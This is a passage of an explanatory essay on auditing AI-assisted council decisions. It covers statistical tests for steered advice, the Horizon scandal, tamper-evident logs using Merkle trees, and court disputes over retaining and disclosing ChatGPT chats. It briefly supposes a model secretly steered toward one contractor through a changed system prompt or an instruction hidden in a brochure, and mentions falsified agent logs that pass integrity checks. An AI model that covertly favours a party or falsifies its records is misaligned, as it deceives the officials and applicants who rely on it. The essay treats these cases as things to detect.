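Here p₀ is the fair rate, 0.5, and p₁ is the rate under steering. The figure 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect bias in either direction and raises a false alarm about one time in twenty when the advice is fair. The figure 0.842 gives the test 80% power, so it detects steering of the stated size four times out of five.

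For a rate of 60%, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.412, or about 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194.

| Rate at which the advice favours Northgate | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

Halving the gap between the steered rate and the fair rate roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed to detect it. A council that compares 60 pairs of bids a year would need more than three years to detect a 60% rate and about 13 to detect 55%. The supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then, so the count would combine decisions from different models. Councils that use the same product could pool their records and get an answer much sooner.

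The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent and that the steered rate stays constant. It also assumes that the reviewer chose Northgate before looking at the results. Someone who tests twenty contractors at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the advice is fair. The records must also include every comparison, since a file of complaints would contain mostly the cases that Northgate won.

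The assumption most likely to fail is that the fair rate is half. Northgate may simply submit better bids, in which case an honest adviser would recommend it 60% of the time. To check, the reviewer can rerun each recorded pair of bids with the two contractors' names swapped and everything else unchanged. A model that judges only the bids will normally choose the same bid under either name. The reviewer then counts the cases in which the model's choice of bid changed. If the name doesn't matter, these changes should come from random variation and favour each contractor about equally often. If 40 changes favour Northgate and 10 favour the other contractor, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

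Swapping names also gives results in days instead of years, but it can detect only a preference for the name. If the model favours Northgate because of the company's writing style or an instruction hidden in its standard brochure, it will still favour the same bid after the names are swapped. To detect either cause, the reviewer would have to remove the brochure or rewrite the bids in a common style and run the comparison again.

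Even a clear preference doesn't prove that anyone intended it. A model might have seen Northgate's name more often in training. To establish manipulation, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as a change to the system prompt shortly before the pattern began.

### Whether slanted advice changes people's decisions

The council cares about who gets the contracts, and a biased recommendation matters less if officials correct it. The records should therefore let a reviewer count the final awards separately from the model's advice. If the model favours Northgate 60% of the time and officials award it half the contracts, they may be compensating for the bias, knowingly or not.

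Experiments give some reason to doubt that people will reliably correct for AI advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared two kinds of decision support in an online experiment with 290 people. One kind recommended an answer, while the other, called "hypothesis-driven", helped people weigh the evidence for possible answers without choosing one. People performed equally well with both, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before reaching a judgement and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to these effects as novices.

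Benk and Miller analysed the results with signal detection theory, which measures how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case separately from how much evidence they need before saying yes. Two officers might each decide 100 applications and get 20 wrong. If one wrongly refuses 10 people and wrongly accepts 10, while the other wrongly refuses 16 and wrongly accepts 4, their accuracy is identical. An office that checked only accuracy would miss that the second officer's mistakes fall mostly on people who should have had help.

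The experiment compared two ways of presenting help, so it is only indirect evidence about deliberately slanted advice. It does suggest that a recommendation can change how people judge a case without making them noticeably worse at the job, and such a change would be hard for them or their managers to spot.

This influence is difficult to measure from ordinary files. An experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), measured automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) by how often people agreed with the AI's recommendations. Researchers can interpret that rate because they control which recommendation each person sees. If a council's files show that an official agreed with the model 90% of the time, the official may have deferred to it, or may have read the same bids and reached the same conclusions.

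Asking the official doesn't help much either, since people overrate their memory of what a chatbot contributed, as Zindulka and colleagues found. A better method is to have officials record a provisional choice in a sample of cases before they see the model's recommendation. If officials often switch from the other bidder to Northgate after reading the advice, but rarely switch the other way, the advice is probably changing their decisions. The council could also show the recommendation first in half the cases, chosen at random. This would show whether seeing it early changes the awards, even if officials don't notice the influence.

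## Proving that records have not been altered

Rerunning a decision is worthless if someone has edited the recorded input since. For years, the British Post Office relied in court on records that its supplier could change remotely. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares this with 90 convictions in the previous eleven years. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself. Parliament quashed the convictions through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024.

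A case usually began with a routine count, when the sub-postmaster compared the cash and stock in the branch with Horizon's figure. If Horizon's figure was higher, the Post Office treated the difference as money the sub-postmaster owed. Some who couldn't explain a shortfall signed the accounts as correct so that they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser gave the High Court's judgment on Horizon in a case brought by 555 claimants. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, he considered whether the system was "robust" and whether its bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts. He found that bugs had caused such discrepancies many times. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied and ran Horizon, could insert, edit or delete a branch's transaction data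 without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

In the version of Horizon that ran until 2010, support staff normally made such corrections through a central server, which gave each correction a counter number higher than any real branch used. Fujitsu's witnesses at first relied on this to argue that a sub-postmaster could always recognise an outside change. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff also worked through the branch's own counter. A transaction inserted that way looked as if somebody in the branch had entered it.

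An internal Fujitsu document from 2002, which later came before the public inquiry, described support staff as having "unrestricted and unaudited" access to every system, including branch counters. The lawyers preparing for the High Court trial apparently lacked a full list of the ways to access the systems remotely. A draft of the *Witness Statement of Torstein Olav Godeseth*, a Fujitsu employee, contains a query about whether the Post Office used any other forms of remote access.

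### What Horizon's audit data could establish

Fujitsu also kept an archive of Horizon transactions. The Post Office obtained extracts from it by sending Fujitsu an Audit Record Query (ARQ). The inquiry asked Fujitsu for a separate account of what these extracts had contained over the years, which Patterson (2023) supplied in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*. Sub-postmasters could not send ARQs themselves. On the counter, they could see at most about the last two months of their own branch's transactions.

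Fujitsu staff told criminal courts that the company sealed each archive file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, and recalculated it when retrieving the file. A matching checksum is good evidence that nobody changed the file while it was in the archive. But if an engineer had inserted a transaction at the branch counter before the file was sealed, the archive would have stored it like a real sale and the checksum would still have matched.

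The extracts could mislead even when the archive was accurate. In October 2012, Horizon automatically reversed a £76.09 telephone bill payment at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire after a communications failure. The data the Post Office normally consulted made it look as if the sub-postmaster had cancelled the payment, and only a fuller extract showed that the system had done it. Helen Rose, a Post Office investigator, warned in 2013 that the Post Office used the basic logs in court and might give a false picture if it didn't know what else to request.

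### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Courts went back to the common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence ...", as the government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it.

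Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* objects that a defendant is unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system. It is less clear how much the presumption affected the Horizon trials. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a sub-postmaster. It also reports the argument that the presumption effectively reversed the burden of proof, as in the cases of Lee Castleton and Seema Misra.

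The Post Office sued Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000. In 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove they were wrong. That rule would have applied even if he had kept the accounts on paper. He had no lawyer, and the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him. In 2010 a court jailed Misra, who was pregnant, over a shortfall of about £74,000, after her lawyers had struggled to obtain Horizon's data and error records.

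The presumption probably mattered most before the trials, because it let the Post Office start by assuming that Horizon was right. Withholding evidence did more obvious damage. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failures to investigate Horizon and disclose its problems. A defendant challenging computer evidence needs the system's error records, whichever side has the burden of proof.

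Reform has been slow. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her revised proposal in March would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and required the court to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew it on 10 March, when the government preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function (Parallel Parliament).

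The *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, however, record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof that a computer worked in every case that uses its output. The concern is reasonable, since an ordinary trial may include phone records, till receipts and camera footage that nobody disputes. The committee approved draft rules on evidence from computer systems, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, in force since 5 October, did not change the hearsay rules, where the draft would have gone, so the presumption still stands.

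In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could prove it without proper access to the system. According to Parallel Parliament, she linked this question to AI. The refused housing applicant would have the same difficulty. Cryptography can remove part of that difficulty by letting the applicant check, without trusting the council, whether anyone has changed a record since a particular time.

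### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function is a published formula that turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

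Storing a hash beside each record isn't enough, because anyone who changes the record can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes each hash depend on all the records before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here H is the hash function, r_i is record number i, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes record 3, then h_3 changes, which changes h_4, and so on to the latest hash. To hide the edit, they must recalculate every later hash. An ordinary computer can do this in moments, so the chain protects the records only if somebody else already holds a copy of the latest hash.

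A chain without an outside copy also does not reveal whether entries are missing from the end. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that see a user's screen, includes a chain whose built-in check detects edited or reordered entries. The paper acknowledges that the check still passes if someone has deleted the latest entries or emptied the log.

With a long chain, checking a single record is slow. The reviewer must recalculate every link from that record to the end, and under the formula above this requires all the later records, including other applicants' files. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the council has eight AI decision records:

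- The software hashes each record, giving h1 to h8.
- It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, giving h12, h34, h56 and h78.
- It does the same again, giving h1234 and h5678.
- It hashes those two together to get one final hash, the root.

The council sends the root to an outside auditor that evening. After the complaint arrives, someone at the council adds a sentence about the medical letter to the model's summary in record 3. Recalculating the tree gives these results:

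| Level | Changed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | h3 | h1, h2, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h34 | h12, h56, h78 |
| Fours | h1234 | h5678 |
| Root | The root | None |

The new root doesn't match the one the auditor holds, so the auditor knows something has changed. A reviewer who wants to check only record 3 needs the record itself, the auditor's root and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678.

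1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Join h3 to h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 to h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 to h5678, hash them, and compare the result with the auditor's root.

If they match, record 3 is the one the council had when it sent the root. The reviewer hasn't read any of the other seven records.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A tree of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), cited in *Right to History* (2026), found that proving one event belonged to a log of 80 million took 3 KB with their tree, and estimated that a chain might need 800 MB.

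Building a tree also takes little time and memory. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) tested a system for small networked devices that processed more than 130,000 log entries a second using less than 5 MB of memory.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of this method protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it checks a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used one to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google had no list of issued certificates that it could have checked for false ones.

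Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs run by several organisations. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari normally reject a public website's certificate if it lacks these timestamps. Each log stores its certificates in a Merkle tree, and the operator regularly signs and publishes the root.

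An outsider can check that a log's operator has added certificates without removing any. If the log has grown from eight certificates to twelve since yesterday, the operator supplies a single hash covering the four new ones. The outsider joins yesterday's root to that hash and hashes the result, which must match today's root.

The mathematics cannot detect a false certificate, so website owners and security companies run monitors, which are programs that download new entries and look for certificates the owner never requested. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Monitoring is less reliable than the logs. From February 2024, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by Cloudflare. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't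 learn of them until September 2025, even though it runs its own monitor.

A dishonest operator could also show different people different histories. It could give a victim's browser a tree that includes a false certificate and give the monitors a tree without it. Each tree would pass every check and have a validly signed root. Two different signed roots for the same log length would prove the deception, but only if someone had both. Browsers reduce the risk by requiring timestamps from more than one log, and independent "witnesses" can compare and countersign roots.

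A council's log would need this protection more than a certificate log does, because anyone can monitor public certificates, but nobody outside the council should be able to browse housing files. The council could publish only its daily root and give each applicant the proof for her own record. For this to work, everyone must see the same root, so the council should send it to several outsiders or print it somewhere public. Surety, a company founded by two pioneers of digital timestamping, has published hashes in the *New York Times* since the 1990s for this purpose.

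### Signed receipts for AI decisions

In 2026, several researchers applied these methods to records of AI use. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each request to an AI system against fixed rules, records whether the request passed, and returns a signed receipt. The prototype signs the receipt with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The receipt gives the record's number and hash and shows whether the record had reached permanent storage when the prototype issued the receipt.

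That last detail addresses a gap in ordinary logging. To save time, software often lets a request proceed and writes the log entry a moment later. If the computer crashes in between, the action has happened but the record of it has gone. Beshane measured the cost of waiting for storage on an Apple M4 Pro chip:

| What the software does before replying | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
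| Checks the rules only | 0.0009 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| Also signs a receipt, without waiting for storage | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Also waits for storage | 16 milliseconds | About 242 |

Waiting for storage makes the system over a hundred times slower, but a 16-millisecond delay is hardly noticeable when a language model may take seconds to answer. At 242 requests a second, one computer could handle about 20 million a day, far more than a council needs. The prototype groups records into Merkle trees afterwards. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking that a record belonged to a tree took about 4 millionths of a second.

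Other designs are faster. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) collects published speeds, including 12,000 events a second in bursts for a clinical AI log and more than a million for a system that uses secure hardware to log operating-system events. These figures come from different machines and kinds of data, and speeds that exclude the wait for storage aren't comparable with Beshane's slowest mode. Speed claims also deserve some caution, because Beshane had to rebuild the prototype after finding that the released version of his earlier system did not reproduce the performance he had reported.

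A receipt is most useful when someone other than the record-keeper holds it. If the council enclosed one with each refusal letter, the applicant could later demand the matching record, and the council could not deny that it existed or substitute another. Horizon gave sub-postmasters no comparable receipt for each transaction. A signed receipt kept in the branch would have helped a sub-postmaster show that a disputed entry had appeared later.

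The prototype stores hashes of requests, not their text. A hash can confirm that a prompt is genuine but can't recreate it, so the council would still have to keep the prompt and the model's output. Beshane's software also doesn't verify the user's identity, the model's name or the time when another program supplies them. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, recommends timestamps from an outside authority. Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and related services, a timestamp from an approved provider carries a legal presumption that its date is accurate and the data are intact. This presumption is much narrower than the English one about computers, because it doesn't imply that the data were correct to begin with.

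### False entries and missing entries

Merkle trees and hash chains can show that a record has not changed since it was logged, but not that it was true when logged. If Horizon had put every transaction in a Merkle tree, a false shortfall would still have passed verification. The falsified agent logs in *Hearsay* passed their hash-chain check for the same reason. Beshane accepts this limit, since a signature proves that someone with the key signed a statement, not that a model produced the answer.

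Moving the recording closer to the model can narrow the gap. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the model in a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't easily interfere with. The processor signs a bundle containing hashes of the grant application, the prompt and the output. An applicant's lawyer could check that the agency used the approved prompt and that nobody edited the output afterwards.

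In the NEH case, such a bundle could have shown which version of the prompt produced the strange rationale about plastics, though it would not have improved the rationale. The lawyer would have had to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the agency would have had to run a model on its own protected hardware instead of using an ordinary ChatGPT account.

Omissions are harder to detect than alterations. If records are numbered consecutively, removing one leaves a gap, but a request that never went through the logging software never gets a number. The operator could also discard a record before adding it to a signed tree, and without a receipt nobody could prove the record had existed.

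Logging at the point of access reduces this risk. A council could block direct connections to AI services from its network and route every request through a gateway that records it. *Right to History* describes a deeper form of logging for AI agents, which records their actions at the level of the operating system, beneath the software that runs the agent. Neither method would record what an officer does on their own phone. A similar gateway for Horizon would have recorded the name and commands of every Fujitsu engineer who connected to a branch counter, and an investigator could then have compared a disputed transaction with the list of connections.

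The gateway's administrator can still turn it off or alter its software, so somebody else should keep a copy of the log, or at least its roots. An independent custodian can't stop the council from submitting false or incomplete records, but it can prevent later changes and notice when submissions stop. It is also easy to check the log against the supplier's invoice. If the supplier billed the council for 10,000 requests in March and the gateway logged 9,400, someone should explain the other 600.

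### Erasing personal data

Record keepers usually store personal text outside the chain or tree and put only its hash inside, so that they can delete the text when the law requires it without altering the log. If the council deletes the applicant's medical letter, the hash remains, and every later calculation still works. *Mandato* does something similar with sensitive values in an agent's instructions, so that its operator can prove them later without keeping large amounts of personal data in the log.

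A plain hash can give away a short or predictable piece of information. There are fewer than 37,000 possible dates of birth in a century, and a laptop could hash them all in well under a second to find the one that matches. Beshane warns that hashing does not keep such values confidential. The remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, before hashing:

c = H(s ‖ m)

Here m is the personal information, s is the salt, and c is the hash that goes into the log. The council stores s and m together, outside the log. While it has both, it can prove that m is genuine. To erase the information, it must destroy both, including any backups. Anyone who still has c can't test guesses at the date of birth without also guessing s, which has far too many possible values to try.

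Another method is to encrypt each person's text with a separate key and later destroy the key. This is convenient when copies of the encrypted text are spread across backups, but it works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key and the encryption stays secure for as long as any copy of the text survives.

Erasure still destroys evidence. The hash of a deleted letter proves that the council had some file at that point, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the letter mentioned a serious illness. The council can limit the loss by hashing each part of the record separately, so that it can delete the letter but keep the instruction to the model, the complainant's place in the ranking and the officer's reason, provided that those parts don't contain the same private details.

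Someone could erase an embarrassing output and claim that data protection rules required it. The log should therefore have a new entry for each erasure, with the number of the erased record, the date, the rule that required the erasure and the person who approved it. If a medical letter is erased the day after a complaint arrives, the reviewer can then see the timing and question the person who approved the erasure.

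## What recording costs in privacy and candour

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect a record once it is kept, but keeping it has drawbacks. A log holds private information about applicants, officials and anyone else they mention, and people may speak less freely if they expect others to read their words. A copyright suit against OpenAI has raised the privacy problem on a very large scale, and economists have measured the effect on candour at the US central bank.

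### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI models, and other publishers later joined. The publishers claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces articles in its answers, and the evidence for that is in users' conversations. OpenAI normally removed a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it.

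In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to stop the deletions. She declined to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would. On 13 May Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all the output it would otherwise delete, including chats that users or privacy laws required it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

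Wang was worried about which chats would survive. When she refused to reconsider three days later, she repeated an example she had put to OpenAI in January, in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such people delete more often than others, the remaining chats will understate the copying, however many there are. OpenAI replied that it still had tens of billions of conversations and that the publishers were only speculating about the rest.

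Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The inference is reasonable, but people also delete chats because they discuss their health or marriage, and nobody had measured how common either reason was.

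According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the text. An official with a free account, like Lee Spell in Kingsland, would have lost the ability to delete chats permanently, while one whose employer paid for Enterprise would have kept it.

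The day after the order, OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter that it would have to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Those people had almost no say in the case. One user, Aidan Hunt, asked to join it and argued that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang denied his request and answered that a private company storing data for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance.

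The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers named, most of them apparently news sites. Limiting preservation to such accounts from the start would have been much less intrusive.

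### The dispute over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of the chats OpenAI had kept. They proposed 1.4 billion chats in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million. In the autumn the two sides disagreed about whether the publishers would get the whole sample or only the relevant part, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed.

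In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats related to their works. That is 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these chats by searching for keywords and for runs of words that matched an article, and to describe the others with statistics on what people used ChatGPT for.

OpenAI also argued that a conversation can still be private after names and contact details are removed, for example if it contains a trading strategy or an account of someone's immigration problems. Removing names may not keep people anonymous either. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters worked out who one of them was. OpenAI also complained that Wang had let the Times withhold its staff's chats with OpenAI's models, after the newspaper said that disclosing them would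 expose its journalism.

Wang considered the whole sample relevant because chats that copied articles supported the publishers, and the rest bore on OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for something else. Stein agreed on 5 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, he accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere", but thought they were protected well enough by the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the evidence. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. He also rejected the plan to search the chats first and hand over only the matches, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright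 litigation* reports.

The point about voluntary submission is weaker than it sounds, because users sent their words to OpenAI to get an answer, and those who pressed "delete" had some reason to think the company would erase them. OpenAI's search proposal would have protected users better, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI, which they were suing, to look for evidence against itself.

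In December 2025, OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, nearly a thousand per chat. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

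In July the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million of those chosen for the sample, about 5%, because they were gone. They also say that OpenAI told the court for two years that it couldn't readily search its logs when it could. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the company did not immediately comment. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* maintains that the company complied with the order to produce the sample and accuses the Times of invading users' privacy. If the publishers are right, some of the chats that both sides knew they needed were lost despite an order to keep everything.

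### Data minimisation, storage limits and erasure

European law requires organisations to justify keeping personal data. Under the data minimisation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in a similar form, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Under the storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data that identify people only for as long as that purpose requires.

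Neither principle forbids detailed records. A council that needs to answer complaints about housing decisions can justify keeping the application, the prompt and the model's ranking. It would struggle to justify keeping an officer's question to the same chatbot about her own blood pressure, or keeping every chat indefinitely in case one proves useful. The data must also be "adequate", so a council can keep too little. A file without the medical letter, for example, may not be enough to decide whether the applicant was wronged.

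The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted in some circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. Exceptions cover data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation, perform a public task or deal with legal claims. So neither a refused applicant nor an official who wants the file hidden can normally make the council destroy it while a complaint is still possible.

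The exception for legal obligations covers only duties under European or national law, so it does not cover an order from a court in New York. OpenAI might have tried to rely on the exception for legal claims, but it would have had to justify keeping millions of Europeans' chats for a dispute that didn't involve them. The agreement that ended the preservation order removed most of this problem because OpenAI no longer had to keep the European data.

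Critics of OpenAI point out that the company created much of its own difficulty, since nobody could have demanded tens of billions of conversations if it had not stored them. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data.

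Thieves could also get hold of the records. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. A full log of a council's AI use would bring together medical letters, debts and family disputes that are otherwise scattered across many files. The council could also receive a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in a case unrelated to its housing decisions. For example, a divorcing husband's lawyer might want to know what his wife had told the council about their marriage.

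### Whether chats with AI are privileged

The law protects some communications from such demands. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to seek or give legal advice. A separate rule protects "work product", which is material prepared for a lawsuit. In early 2026, American courts had to decide whether either protection covers what a person types into a chatbot.

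Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to work out his defence after he learned he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers said he had included information from them in the exchanges and later shared the results with them, but they had not told him to use Claude.

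In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read documents Heppner had prepared using Claude. Attorney-client privilege did not protect them because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' text and disclose it to others, including government authorities. Judge Rakoff thought it might have made a difference if Heppner had consulted Claude at his lawyers' direction, but he had not. The documents were not work product either, because Heppner had prepared them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

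Rakoff supported his view of confidentiality with a ruling Stein had made six weeks earlier about an anonymised sample of ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. Stein had accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere and asked whether the safeguards were good enough. Rakoff cited him for the broader claim that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in such chats, and the ruling thus helped prosecutors to read one man's notes on his own defence.

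On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion on work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman without a lawyer had used ChatGPT and other tools to prepare her employment discrimination case, and the judge refused to let her opponents see the material. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, he wrote that generative AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that if uploading text to one waived the protection, hardly any modern way of drafting a document would preserve it.

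A third judge tried to protect both sides. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) let another employee without a lawyer claim work product protection for his use of AI, but required him to name any tool he had used with the employer's confidential information (eDiscovery Today, *Use of AI Does Not Eliminate All Expectations of Privacy, Says Court*, 2026). She also added terms on AI to the order governing confidential material in the case.

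Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split, although differences between the cases explain part of it. Warner and Morgan represented themselves in civil cases, where the federal rule expressly covers material that a party prepares for herself. Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges. The disagreement about confidentiality is harder to explain by these differences. Bridget Mary McCormack and Shlomo Klapper argue that Rakoff was wrong to treat Claude as somebody Heppner was talking to, while the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends him.

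Officials are safest assuming that an opposing lawyer may read their chats. A council officer who asks a public chatbot "Could we be sued for refusing this family?" may be creating evidence for the family, whereas the council solicitor's answer to the same question is normally privileged.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, began taping its meetings in the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish these, and to publish future transcripts about five years after each meeting.

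Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". His warning could be checked because the forgotten transcripts preserved what members had said when they thought no outsider would ever read them. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat treated the disclosure as a natural experiment, a real event that changes conditions much as a researcher would.

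They first had to turn talk into numbers. They counted each member's statements, questions and references to figures, and used a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It sorted the vocabulary into 40 topics, such as inflation or the banking system, and estimated the share of each member's speech on each one. From those shares they could calculate how narrowly a member spoke:

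concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₄₀²

Here s₁ is the share of speech on the first topic, and so on. A member who splits her time equally between two topics scores 0.5, and one who splits it equally among ten scores 0.1. The researchers also measured how closely each member's mix of topics matched the rest of the committee's.

A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 would be misleading, because the economy changed too, and from February 1994 the committee began announcing its decisions straight after meetings. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience at the Federal Reserve. Newcomers have less of a reputation and more to gain or lose from a published transcript, so they should react more strongly. The comparison takes this form:

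y_it = α_i + δ_t + η E_it + φ (D_t × E_it) + ε_it

The measure y, for member i at meeting t, depends on the member's usual style (α), anything that affected everyone at that meeting (δ), and the member's years of experience (E). D is 0 before the disclosure and 1 after it, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The important number is φ, the change in the effect of experience once members knew about the transcripts. Suppose newcomers' references to figures rose from four to nine a meeting, and veterans' from five to six. The economy could explain a rise of one in both groups, but the newcomers' extra four would need another explanation.

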